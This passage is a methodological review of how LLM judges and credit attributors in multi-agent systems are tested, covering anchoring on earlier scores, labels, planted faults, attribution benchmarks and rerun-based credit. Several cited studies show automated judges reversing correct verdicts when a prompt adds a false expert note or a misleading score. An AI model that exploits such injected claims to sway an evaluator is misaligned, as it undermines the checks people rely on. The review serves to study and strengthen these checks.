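Several experiments have changed a verdict or label in a judge's prompt while keeping the work the same. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight language models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. The prompt had three versions. One gave no history, one noted that the text was a revision, and one added an attempt number and an earlier score to that note. The earlier score was random and always below 4, the threshold for acceptance.

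The earlier score lowered the average grade for seven of the eight models compared with no history. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades fell by 0.71 points (95% interval 0.25 to 1.14) and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's barely changed. Averaged over the models, grades fell by about 0.3 points for each kind of text except code review, where they fell by 0.05.

When GPT-4.1 graded one piece of creative writing, its average grade fell from 5.00 to 4.36 if the prompt included an earlier score, but it made almost no difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. A movement index compares the results of showing one score with those of showing another, so it would have been close to 0 here. The version with no score is needed to detect the drop.

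On one summary, GPT-4.1's grade rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score, which corresponds to an index of 0.27 if the relationship holds across the scale. Telling the model to disregard earlier scores reduced this effect to about zero, but showing the history still lowered grades by 0.46, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. Asking the model to reason step by step first increased the drop to 0.63.

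These results do not show that the earlier score alone was responsible. The prompts with a score also included an attempt number, and Kapetanovic and colleagues note that they had no matching prompt with an irrelevant number. All the earlier scores were low, so the experiment cannot show whether a high one would have raised the grades.

### Labels and explanations

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to choose the better of two summaries. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that extracts sentences. In the main experiments, a single language model had written both as paraphrases with the same content, so there was little real difference between them. The researchers compared the models' verdicts without labels to their verdicts with nominally true labels, swapped labels, and an uninformative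 badge.

Their measure is the share of all movement in the verdicts that went towards the label. With true labels it was 1.00 for all five models when they gave a verdict directly. With swapped labels it was close to 0, and with the badge it was about 1.00 for three of the five.

The measure does not support the conclusion that judges follow true labels and resist false ones. It ignores the size of a shift, so a share of 1.00 could describe a tiny one, and a share of 0 could mean either that verdicts did not move or that they moved away from the label. The same pattern would appear if true and false labels both pushed verdicts towards the same one of the two summaries. In another experiment, Tapwal and colleagues showed the swapped labels first and then corrected them, and the models changed between 76% and 85% of their direct verdicts. The verdicts were clearly not firm, though some of those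 changes may only reflect asking twice.

The paper's larger concern is rationalisation, in which a judge's explanation follows the label instead of the evidence behind the verdict. The results are mixed. When the verdict stayed the same, Mistral-7B's explanations leaned towards the label about 43% of the time, compared with 10% or less for three other models. An explanation that leaned neither way would count as one half on this measure, so 43% is not a convincing sign of rationalisation.

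The results give some reason not to treat an attributor's explanation as a check on its credits. Zehle's attributor writes a comparison of the runs before it gives any credits, but it can already see the global scores. Tapwal and colleagues found that asking their judges to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first offered little protection. The share of movement towards true labels stayed between 0.91 and 1.00. It fell to between 0 and 0.77 when the judges had to quote evidence and commit to notes before scoring, but they then also called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs a tie.

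### Judges that can check the work

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone else's verdict sways models that can run the code and inspect the files. The researchers gave four models these tools and the full record of an agent's work, and asked whether the agent had completed its task. Each model judged each run three times, and they took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with one added sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion.

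In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it still confirmed all 200 but wrote that it would defer to the expert, and it failed the run with a confidence of 0.70.

Over five datasets, the false note reversed this many of the verdicts that had been correct:

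| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 | 11% |

GPT-OSS-120B is also the default attributor in CANTANTE. The model's rate varied from 6% on web research to 48% on database tasks. It was 36% on repairs to real software, so the small effect that Kapetanovic and colleagues found on code review is little reassurance for a programming workflow.

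The models did not follow the note blindly. The note always contradicted the first verdict, so it was correct whenever that verdict was wrong. GPT-OSS-120B accepted a correct note 42% of the time (120 of 289) and a false one 28% of the time. A developer can make the same comparison with an attributor. She first records the credits it gives without a score, then measures how far they move when she adds the true score and when she adds the flipped one. If the attributor weighs the score against the traces, its credits should move further towards the true score than towards the flipped one.

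On four of the five datasets, a false report of failure also reversed more correct verdicts than a false report of success. On one set of database tasks, the figures were 61% for false failure and 34% for false success. If attributors behave similarly, adding a 0 to the prompt would move credits further than adding a 1, and the index would average the two effects. Reporting each movement from the no-score version separately would show the difference.

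Brown and colleagues also ran a task closer to attribution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read failed runs and marked which of seven or nine kinds of error each contained. The researchers then gave it a note and measured what share of the unmarked kinds it added. It added 46% to 65% after reading that certain errors were present, but 22% to 24% after only being asked to check for them. The share also varied with the note's supposed source, from 80% for a domain expert to 54% for an automated checker and 38% for another language-model judge.

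### From one verdict to several credits

These experiments make it likely that an attributor's credits depend on the score in its prompt, but they give much less evidence about how that dependence is divided among agents. Most of the judges gave a single grade or verdict, so their results can't show whether changing the score also changes the credit of agents that were not at fault. An attributor might react just as strongly to the score and still change only the credit of the agent at fault.

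The information given to the model also differs in reliability. The earlier scores in Kapetanovic and colleagues' study were random, and the notes in Brown and colleagues' study were often false, whereas a global score from hidden tests is usually right, and Zehle's instructions tell the model to base its credits on it. However, an automatic test result may carry more authority than a reviewer's passing remark, and Brown and colleagues found that even a remark from a reviewer who admitted to having "only skimmed" the run reversed 11% of correct verdicts on average.

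Some attributors receive much more specific hints than a global score. *MAS-Gate* (2026) tells a model that the run failed, gives it the correct answer and a ranked list of the most suspicious agents, then asks which agent was responsible. Like the notes naming particular errors, this list gives the model a judgment about individual agents. Shuffling the names would show how far the model's choice depends on the ranking. *BLADE* (2026) compares methods for the same task without giving any of them the correct answer, which removes one source of influence but also some useful evidence.

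### Reordering and renaming the agents

The order and names of the agents in the prompt can also influence credits. *BabelJudge* (2026) argues that the biases of judges that read text, including a preference for certain positions, also affect judges that read records of agents' work. To test for this, the developer keeps the outputs and scores unchanged, lists the agents in a different order and measures how much each output's credit changes. Listing order, unlike the score, carries no evidence about agents that worked in parallel, so their credits should not change. If the agents worked in sequence, the prompt should state the order in which they acted, because the original listing might have conveyed it.

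The test can catch an attributor that gives the credit each agent deserves to the next agent on the list, an error that correlations and repeat readings could not catch. Reordering the list changes which agent comes next, so the same outputs no longer receive the same credits.

Agent names need a separate test. The developer can replace "planner" and "coder" with neutral names, or swap the names of two agents with the same role. She has to change the names throughout the trace, because agents often refer to one another by name. Zehle's prompt also lists the agents' names separately from their outputs, and the model may write its credits in the order of that list. Each credit can then influence the next, so it makes sense to reorder the list and the outputs separately.

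These changes could settle why, among Zehle's three identical executors, the later ones' credits followed the global score more closely. Zehle points to the merging agent's preference for the last answer it reads, but the attributor probably read the executors in a fixed order too, and could have had the same habit. Reordering them throughout the workflow would change both inputs at once and leave the cause unclear. Reordering only the attributor's input separates the two explanations. With invented correlations, reversing the list would give:

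| | Executor 1 | Executor 2 | Executor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Reversed, if the merging agent is the cause | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Reversed, if the attributor is the cause | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

A result between the last two rows would mean that both contribute. Zehle found the same pattern with a different attributor model, but this does not rule out attributor bias, because two models can share the same bias.

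The developer can also test Zehle's explanation without the attributor, using the existing traces. Among runs in which the executors disagreed, the developer can count how often the merging agent submitted each executor's answer. If it chose the third executor's answer no more often than the first's when both were equally accurate, the explanation would lose most of its support.

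## Planting faults in known agents

The reverse experiment keeps the global score the same and changes what one agent did. A developer takes a run that passed, puts an error into one agent's output and runs the attributor again. If the workflow still passes, an attributor that copies the global score will give the same credits as before. A useful attributor should lower the credit of the agent with the error. The developer knows which agent was at fault because she planted the error.

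### Making a faulted copy of a run

1. The developer picks a run that passed and checks that every agent did its job properly.
2. She edits one agent's output so that it contains a single error.
3. She reruns the agents that act later, so that they respond to the edited output.
4. She scores the new run.
5. The attributor reads the clean run and the faulted copy in separate calls, and she compares each agent's credits.

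Without the third step, the coder would seem to be following a plan that is no longer in the trace. But the rerun agents may also write something different by chance, so she should rerun them from the unedited output too, and use that run as the control if it still passes and contains no new mistakes. If the attributor reads runs in groups of three, the faulted copy replaces the control and the other two runs stay the same.

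A fault is silent if the global score stays the same and loud if the score changes. The four programming runs from the start show both kinds if we treat run A as the clean run and the other three as its faulted copies. The table shows how far each agent's credit drops from run A, in the order planner, coder, validator.

| Planted fault | Score | Careful reader | Echo with role weights | Identity attributor |
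|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the code (B) | 1 to 0 | 0.1, 1.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 1.6, 0.4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Bad plan, coder follows it (C) | 1 to 0 | 1.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.6, 1.6, 0.4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Bad plan, coder ignores it (D) | stays 1 | 0.9, -0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If the developer planted only bugs in code, the echo with role weights would pass, because the coder's credit drops the most. She would catch it if she also planted a loud fault in the planner and saw the same three drops. The silent fault immediately exposes both echoes, as well as an attributor that works out the result itself and copies it.

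To summarise many pairs, write $d_b$ for the drop in agent $b$'s credit. If $a$ is the agent with the planted fault, and $U$ is a set of other agents whose work gives no reason for a lower credit, the developer computes

$$D_a = d_a - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{b \in U} d_b$$

and averages it over the pairs. For the careful reader and the bug in the code, with the planner as the only member of $U$, this is 1.3 - 0.1 = 1.2. An attributor that gives the right credits to the wrong agents will have a negative average on such faults.

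The best members of $U$ are agents that acted before the edit, since their outputs are identical in both runs. Agents that acted after it may deserve different credit. For example, a validator that approves a planted bug has made its own mistake, and a coder that works around a bad plan has done well. No agent acts before the planner, so when the fault is in the plan, she has to read what the later agents wrote and decide which of them belong in $U$.

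If she plants an error in 100 plans and 30 of the workflows still pass, some of those 30 silent faults may have hardly mattered. She needs to check how serious each one is, which she can do by replaying the faulted plan several times. If a workflow that normally passes 90% of the time passes only 50% of the time with the faulted plan, the error is serious, even in the replays that passed. The test also assumes that credit measures how well an agent did its part. If credit instead measures how much an agent changed this run's score, it should not fall for a silent fault, because the fault did not change the score.

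The opposite case is a good agent in a failed run. Suppose a run has both a bad plan and a bug in the code. The developer replaces the plan with a sound one, reruns the coder and puts the same bug into the coder's new program. The run's score stays at 0, but the planner's credit should rise. CANTANTE depends on its attributor to detect such cases.

### What paired runs reveal about a judge

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the runs of a single agent at a simulated customer-support desk. For each refund request, a fixed script verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or passes the case to a person, and replies. The script is correct by construction. A program then plants a fault with one edit and replays the run, so every response from the desk's software is genuine. The test set has 100 clean runs and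 50 runs for each of six kinds of fault, and all 400 have exact labels.

| Planted fault | Right refund or referral? | Reply to customer changes? |
|---|---|---|
| looks up the order again instead of the policy | yes | no |
| asks for the policy of an invented item | yes | no |
| refunds without checking eligibility | in half the runs | no |
| refunds an unauthorised amount | no | no |
| stops before acting | no | yes |
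| adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | yes |

Mohammadi calls a fault silent if the customer still gets the right refund or referral, whether or not the reply changes. An unauthorised refund is a loud fault, but a judge that reads only the reply cannot detect it because the reply still states the authorised amount.

One judge, the open model Qwen2.5-14B, saw only the request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulted runs for the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged. It could not have detected these faults, because its input was identical to its input for the clean run.

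Comparing each faulted run with the clean run it came from exposes this. Let $f_k$ be 1 if the judge flags faulted run $k$ and 0 if it does not, and let $f_k^0$ be the same for its clean parent. Paired discrimination is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(f_k - f_k^0\right)$$

which was zero for all four kinds. The judge simply distrusted certain requests. It flagged 23 of 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, and none of the 50 clean runs in three kinds of case that called for a referral. The program could plant two of the faults only in refund runs, and the judge seemed to detect those two best.

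Separating loud faults from silent ones did not remove the problem. The judge flagged 84% of loud faults and 45% of silent ones, but paired discrimination was only +0.39 for loud faults and +0.05 for silent ones. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged 20% to 26% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, and paired discrimination was again zero.

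The same model did far better when it was given the whole run and instructions to check each step. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, though, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of real runs were faulty, about 40% of the judge's flags would be wrong.

This judge was weak at catching invented promises, which it flagged in only 9 of 50 runs. It caught a made-up voucher in all 8 runs, but caught the other three made-up sentences only once in 42 runs. In one run it went through all six steps and approved them, missing a reply that reported cancelling a subscription nobody had mentioned.

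### The instructions matter as well as the trace

The two judges differed in what they saw and in what they had to do. Mohammadi therefore tested all four combinations on the same model. Paired discrimination on the faults that leave the reply unchanged was:

| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the reply | 0.00 | -0.01 |
| Saw every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

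When the judge was given every step but asked only about the reply, it still caught all 100 refunds that skipped the check or had the wrong amount. It caught 32 of the 50 requests for the policy on an invented item, and only 6 of the 50 repeated order look-ups. Neither of these last two faults affected what the customer received.

An attributor might also miss silent faults. Zehle instructs the model to explain differences in score, which gives it little reason to look for a mistake that changed no score. If an attributor misses such faults, the developer can try asking it to assess each agent's output before it explains the result.

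Mohammadi also tested a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was about zero. It still named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulted runs it flagged. A model can therefore fail to distinguish faulted runs from clean ones and still locate most of the faults. If a model like this scored agents, it would mark them down in nearly every run, but might mark the agent at fault down further.

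Because the desk has only one agent, these results show whether a judge detects a fault, but not whether it attributes it to the right agent. To adapt the method, the developer plants faults in each agent in turn and replaces the yes-or-no flag with the credit, which gives the drops $d_b$ above. She also records whether each fault appears in the attributor's input. CANTANTE's attributor, for example, is not given bugs that the coder fixed before its last draft. If the fixed program is the same as the control's, the average drop should be zero, so a clear drop would suggest a mistake in the experiment.

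If $D_a$ has a standard deviation of 0.6 across pairs, a hundred independent pairs give a 95% interval of about ±0.12. Pairs that share a clean run are not independent, so she should compute the interval by resampling the clean runs, keeping all of each run's faulted copies with it. Mohammadi does this for the pooled figures.

### Benchmarks of blame

Developers can also test an attributor on failed runs that people have labelled. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs. For each failure, they identified the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the agent that made it.

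The best method for identifying the responsible agents had GPT-4o read the whole log at once, and it found 53.5% of them. The best method for finding the steps had the model read one step at a time. It found 14.2%, only slightly better than the roughly 12% that random guessing would find, averaged over the two types of team in the benchmark.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, later reported finding up to 36.2% of faulty steps in tests on Who&When and a second benchmark. Their method builds a graph of which steps affected which, then estimates how much correcting each step would improve the result. Pachedzhiev (2026), in *Fault Localization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, pointed a judge to up to five suspicious steps before it read the full trace. Only one of four ways of choosing the steps improved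 accuracy, and it gave a modest gain while using more than four times as many tokens.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports results on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the faulty steps in one system, Claude Sonnet 5 found 57.2% and o3 found 56.3%. These results do not measure progress since 2025, because Who&When Pro, unlike Who&When, uses planted errors.

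### Failures with several defensible causes

All these scores assume that there is one correct answer about which agent to blame for each failure. An example from Pachedzhiev shows why that can be doubtful. A user asks for an evening martial arts class within five minutes' walk of the New York Stock Exchange. The agent that searches the web suggests a class 12 to 15 minutes away, and the agent in charge passes it on to the user. A developer could reasonably blame either the search or the failure to check its result. Under Who&When's rule, the search would be blamed because it came first, but the agent in charge could also have prevented the failure.

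*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. Three experts independently marked every step that they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The paper argues that experts disagree because they have different ideas of what the team should have done. For example, one expert might expect the team to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. Some of the disagreement could also come from oversights, or from one expert being stricter than the others, and the percentages do not separate these causes.

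The benchmark ranks the steps by how many experts marked them and compares this with a model's ranking. A perfect match scores 1, and rankings score higher when they put the most widely marked steps near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on a hand-built team, where random rankings scored 0.13, and 0.79 on automatically built teams, where random rankings scored 0.31.

In and colleagues conclude that models did badly on Who&When because the benchmark accepts only a single answer, not because the models lacked ability. Their results only partly support this, because they also tested newer models than GPT-4o, combined three answers from each, and used a measure that gives partial credit. Scoring the same answers against a single label as well would show how much the labels matter.

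A planted fault avoids part of this problem because we know which output the developer changed. But that does not make the agent with the changed output solely to blame for everything that followed. An attributor can reasonably lower the validator's score too for approving a planted bug, which is another reason to leave the validator out of $U$.

### How planted errors give themselves away

Planting a fault can leave a mark that an attributor can find without understanding the mistake. Xu and Gao looked for such marks in Who&When Pro, whose makers planted errors by adding an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step and letting the run continue.

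They trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without comparing it to the query or to other steps, and picks the step with the highest score. Using only the agent's written reasoning, the classifier found the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays a text game, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of smolagents. These are the only two text systems in the benchmark that record the agent's reasoning at each step.

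In ALFAgent, the classifier identified the error from common words such as "already", "keeps" and "now". In one run, the faulty step claims that "the book has been accounted for", although an earlier step shows that the agent has not found it. A person would have to check the earlier step to be sure, but the classifier used only the wording. Xu and Gao note that they cannot tell whether the classifier detected traces of the planting or mistakes that a careful reader would also notice from that step alone.

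ALFAgent's runs had a second sign of where the error was planted, because the agent's steps after it contained no written reasoning. Someone who always picked the last step with reasoning would find the error in 310 of 311 runs without reading what any step said.

To test whether judges rely on where the reasoning stops, Xu and Gao filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with sensible sentences about the task. The reasoning then ran to the end, while the error stayed in place. Their cue-following measure is how often a judge switches to the new last step with reasoning, among runs where it had picked the original one.

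GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 never followed the mark in this way, and their accuracy fell by 4.2 and 9.0 percentage points respectively. Two small models that Xu and Gao had trained on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7% to 100% on the original runs but then lost between 31 and 99 points.

The trained models rarely moved to the new last step either (at most 8.4% of cases). Most of their wrong answers were other steps after the error. The drop in accuracy showed how much the models depended on the mark, which Xu and Gao would have missed if they had counted only the answers that followed it. Adding one generic sentence after the error also lowered the trained models' accuracy by 1 to 59 points, but for two of them the same sentence did not lower accuracy when it came before the error.

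### Blaming every agent

The choice of metric can also hide the fact that an attributor only copies the overall result. On a failed run, an identity attributor, which gives each agent the run's overall result, marks down every agent. Xu and Gao tested this strategy on Aegis, a benchmark of 600 conversations in which the task is to identify the faulty agents.

They scored the judge in two ways. Micro-F1 pools the agents from all the conversations and balances the share of blamed agents that were faulty with the share of faulty agents that the judge blamed. The exact-set score counts a conversation as correct only if the judge names all the faulty agents and no others.

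| | Micro-F1 | Exact sets |
|---|---|---|
| Blame every agent | 49.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 20.7% |

A judge that reads the conversation does no better on micro-F1 than one that blames every agent. The difference is large on the exact-set score, although even GPT-4.1 is right only about a fifth of the time. Part of the problem was that some names did not match because of capital letters or stray spaces. Correcting them raised GPT-4.1's lead on micro-F1 to 4.3 points but barely changed its lead on exact sets. A developer who turns credits into blame, for instance by blaming every agent with a negative credit, should report exact-set scores and compare them with those from blaming everyone.

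### Planting faults that leave no mark

The edited output and its control should be produced in the same way. If a language model rewrites the coder's program to add a bug, it should also rewrite the control's program without adding one. Otherwise the attributor could identify the edited program from the rewriting model's style. The later steps should also contain the same kinds of text in both runs, which would have removed the mark in ALFAgent.

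Even a careful design can introduce unintended clues. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulted runs, the agent paid out a different sum from the authorised refund, but the reply still stated the authorised amount because it was copied unchanged from the clean run. Judges that saw every step therefore had an extra clue. When Mohammadi let a real model run the desk for comparison, its replies stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 cases.

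The strongest protection is to make the same text right in one run and wrong in another. Suppose one query asks for a program that merges only overlapping intervals, and another asks for one that also merges touching intervals. The developer writes a sound plan for each query and then swaps them. Each plan now appears once as good work and once as a fault, so anyone who reads only the plan will judge it correctly exactly half the time. If the hidden tests contain no touching intervals, the swapped plans will usually be silent faults too.

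For faults that don't allow a swap, the developer can copy Xu and Gao's method and train a simple classifier to tell edited outputs from their controls one at a time, then test it on new queries. With 200 test outputs, half of them edited, guessing would usually be right 43% to 57% of the time. If the classifier does much better, she should find out which words it relied on, because the edit may have left a mark, though some bugs are obvious on their own.

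She also needs many wordings of each fault. Mohammadi's judge caught invented promises of vouchers very well but missed nearly all the others, so testing it on only one kind would have given a misleading result. She should spread the faults over agents, positions and types of query, so that an attributor that always blames the coder or the last step scores poorly. If she uses planted faults to improve the attributor's instructions, she should test it on faults from a different source.

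Some of the test cases should be failures that nobody planted. AFTraj, the third benchmark in Xu and Gao's audit, contains both kinds. They compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that they had trained to read one turn at a time:

| | 108 planted errors | 55 natural failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-turn classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The two tie overall only because the benchmark contains about twice as many planted errors as natural ones. Task type may explain some of the difference, since all coding failures were planted and most natural failures came from tool-using tasks. On tool-using tasks alone, the classifier's advantage on planted errors shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the interval included zero.

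A similar problem appeared at Mohammadi's desk. When a real model handled 60 requests, a rule-based checker found faults in 13 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The judge instructed to check each step had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops but caught only 6 of these 13. The seven it missed all ended with a reply that sounded as if the agent had dealt with the request, whereas the planted versions ended with a promise to get back to the customer.

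## Comparing the credits with reruns of the workflow

Planted faults test whether an attributor detects mistakes that the developer chose. To check the attributor's credits on ordinary runs, the developer can change one agent, rerun the workflow and use the change in the score as the reference for that agent's credit. Reruns are expensive and their results vary by chance, so she has to choose carefully what to change and how many times to rerun the workflow.

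### Agreement in order and agreement in size

Credits can put the agents or messages in the right order and still misjudge how much each one matters. The Spearman correlation checks only the order. A common measure for size is $R^2$, which compares predictions $\hat y_k$ with measured values $y_k$ whose average is $\bar y$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (y_k - \hat y_k)^2}{\sum_k (y_k - \bar y)^2}$$

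Perfect predictions give an $R^2$ of 1. Predicting the average every time gives 0, and worse predictions give a negative number with no lower limit. If every prediction is too high by the same amount $b$, and the measured values have standard deviation $\sigma$, then $R^2 = 1 - (b/\sigma)^2$. With $b = 0.45$ and $\sigma = 0.07$, $R^2$ is about -40, even though the predictions rank the measured values perfectly.

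Credits only need to rank two plans correctly for a developer to choose between them on one query. If the developer averages credits over queries, as CANTANTE does, the size of the differences also matters. Suppose planner prompt A is better than prompt B by 0.1 on each of two queries and worse by 0.5 on a third, so B is better on average. An attributor that ranks the prompts correctly on all three queries but always gives a difference of 0.4 would give A the higher average credit.

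### Imagining that an agent is missing

A language model might replace reruns by predicting their results. Cui, Yao and colleagues proposed this in *Efficient Leave-One-Out Approximation in LLM Multi-Agent Debate Based on Introspection* (2025). They asked the agents in a debate to revise their answers while ignoring one agent's responses.

Lu and colleagues tested a version of the idea in which a separate judge does the imagining. They used four benchmarks: PlanCraft, where agents craft items in a game like Minecraft; WorkBench, with office tasks such as scheduling and email; BrowseComp-Plus, with research questions about a fixed set of documents; and LiveCodeBench, with competitive programming problems. They organised four or five workers in four ways on each benchmark. Independent workers never communicate, while decentralised workers share their findings. In a centralised team, an orchestrator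 hands out the subtasks and writes the final answer. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but its workers can talk to each other.

They then ran every possible subteam, 31 of them for five workers and 63 with an orchestrator. The judge read the task and the full team's transcripts, with some agents marked as absent, and predicted whether the others would have succeeded without them. These were the results for centralised teams on PlanCraft:

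| Judge | Rank correlation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.80 | -11.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.69 | -21.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.74 | -15.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | -39.5 |

GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and in decentralised teams it did much worse, with an $R^2$ of -10.2 compared with 0.78. On individual PlanCraft tasks, 30% to 52% of the judge's predictions were wrong, and most of the errors were predictions of success for subteams that failed.

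The credits kept the right order because the judges could usually identify the weaker subteams. But most subteams did badly, and the judges overestimated their success rates, which made the sizes of the credits wrong. In centralised and hybrid teams, the true average success rate over all subteams was 0.11 to 0.15, and judges with more elaborate instructions overestimated it by 0.43 to 0.47.

The judges' errors did not cancel when one prediction was subtracted from another, as an equal overestimate for every subteam would have. Shapley values based on imagined removal had a median size of 0.048, compared with 0.026 for real removal, and the judges exaggerated the orchestrators' effects most. Mixing predictions with real scores is riskier still, because even an equal overestimate would not cancel. If the full team really scores 0.8 and would score 0.5 without the planner, a judge that predicts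 0.8 for the smaller team gives the planner a credit of 0 instead of 0.3.

The LiveCodeBench results suggest one reason the judges were too optimistic. Only the coder could write programs there, so every subteam without it scored 0. The judges' predictions for these subteams were nearly right, at 0.00 to 0.10, when the agents worked independently, but much higher when the agents communicated. With communication, the other agents' transcripts probably still contained the coder's program or comments on it, and the judge would have had to work out what those agents could have written without seeing it. Any attributor that estimates an agent's effect from a finished trace has the same difficulty.

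Better prompting did not solve the problem. Taking the majority of three predictions raised GPT-5-mini's rank correlation for hybrid PlanCraft teams from -0.08 to 0.65 but lowered $R^2$ from -2.2 to -17.1. Asking the judge to follow a rubric or revise its first answer did not consistently help either.

Using the predictions to choose which agent to drop often lowered success. Lu and colleagues removed the agent that each method ranked as the best one to drop, then tested the smaller team on 200 new tasks. Success stayed the same or rose in 12 of 16 combinations of benchmark and team structure when the rankings came from real removal, but fell in 11 of 16 when they came from imagined removal.

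Imagined removal is much cheaper, though. For PlanCraft, the paper reports an average of 0.41 million tokens for imagined removal and 2.17 million for real removal, but doesn't say what unit these averages cover. Over all the subteams of one team structure, imagined removal used 20.5 million tokens (about $7) and real removal used 95.7 million (about $264). Real reruns that removed only one agent at a time cost about $57, so a developer who needs only leave-one-out values can often afford them.

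This experiment is a good reason to check some of a model's account of what would have happened before accepting it. It does not directly test an attributor like Zehle's, which grades what each agent did and makes no predictions about a smaller team.

### Tracing the content of one run

Jiang and colleagues also avoid reruns, but they give the language model smaller tasks. Their method starts from the items in the final output that earn points under a scoring rubric and traces each item back through the messages. The model identifies whether an agent introduced a piece of content, passed it on or derived it from earlier content. A program then works out which sets of agents were sufficient to produce each item and uses the Shapley formula to divide the item's points among the agents.

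For example, suppose a rubric gives 3 points for handling touching intervals. The coder wrote the code for this case, and both the planner and the validator had pointed it out, so either reminder would have been enough. The coder gets 2 points, and the planner and the validator get 0.5 each. Leave-one-out would give both of them nothing.

The test used 50 medical questions and a team of three agents, with exact Shapley values from reruns as the reference. The Kendall correlation measured how well the method's ranking of the agents matched the reference ranking, based on how many pairs of agents appear in the same order in both.

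| Method | Correlation with exact Shapley values | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing content | 0.814 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out reruns | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| Judge that assigns the credits directly | 0.479 | 13.7 |

The judge in the last row is the closest to a simple attributor, and it did worst. But the test favoured tracing because the three agents worked separately and a later step combined their answers. This setup meets the conditions under which Jiang and colleagues prove that their values equal the classical Shapley values. They also left out rubric items whose scores varied when the scoring was repeated.

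In four workflows with more varied roles, the traced values had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the score drops after removing each agent, and 0.87 with the drops after planting moderate or severe errors. These correlations are encouraging, but a trace shows only who supplied the content. Finding out whether the coder would have handled touching intervals without any reminder takes a rerun. Tracing also needs a score that divides into separate items, which a single pass/fail test does not provide.

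### Choosing a change that matches the decision

Removing an agent is the right test for a developer who is thinking of dropping it, but it can be misleading for other decisions. On LiveCodeBench, Lu and colleagues found that removing the coder lowered success by 0.62 to 0.64 (measured by Shapley value) in teams without an orchestrator. Giving the coder an optimised prompt raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03, because its prompt was already good enough.

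The comparison covered four interventions: real removal, imagined removal, replacing an agent's model with GPT-OSS-120B, and replacing its prompt with one from the optimiser GEPA. In teams with an orchestrator, removing it always did the most damage, with Shapley values of -0.16 to -0.34, but replacing its model had an effect of between -0.04 and +0.03. A developer who ranked agents by the effect of removing them would therefore spend money on the orchestrator's model and gain almost nothing.

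Results improved when the measurement matched the decision. When only one agent could be given its new prompt, choosing the agent by the measured effect of the new prompts led to 48.0% success on average, compared with 44.2% when choosing by Shapley values computed by removing agents, as an earlier method called CG-OPO does. However, GEPA had already rewritten every agent's prompt before this comparison, so the measurements show which finished prompt to use, which is easier than predicting whose prompt is worth rewriting.

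ShapleyFlow, a 2025 method, computes Shapley values by swapping the model behind each of four predefined components, such as planning or acting, while keeping the component in place. The workflow still runs after any swap, so nobody has to invent a score for a team with a missing part. But the values depend on the substitute model. When Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes on PlanCraft, the ranking of the agents changed, especially near the bottom.

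The choice between leave-one-out and Shapley values mattered less than the choice of intervention. For real removal, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.82. The correlation fell to 0.10 in decentralised WorkBench teams, where two workers had the same role. Even so, acting on either ranking gave nearly the same success, with an average difference of 0.004 on a measure whose typical value was 0.38. Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens.

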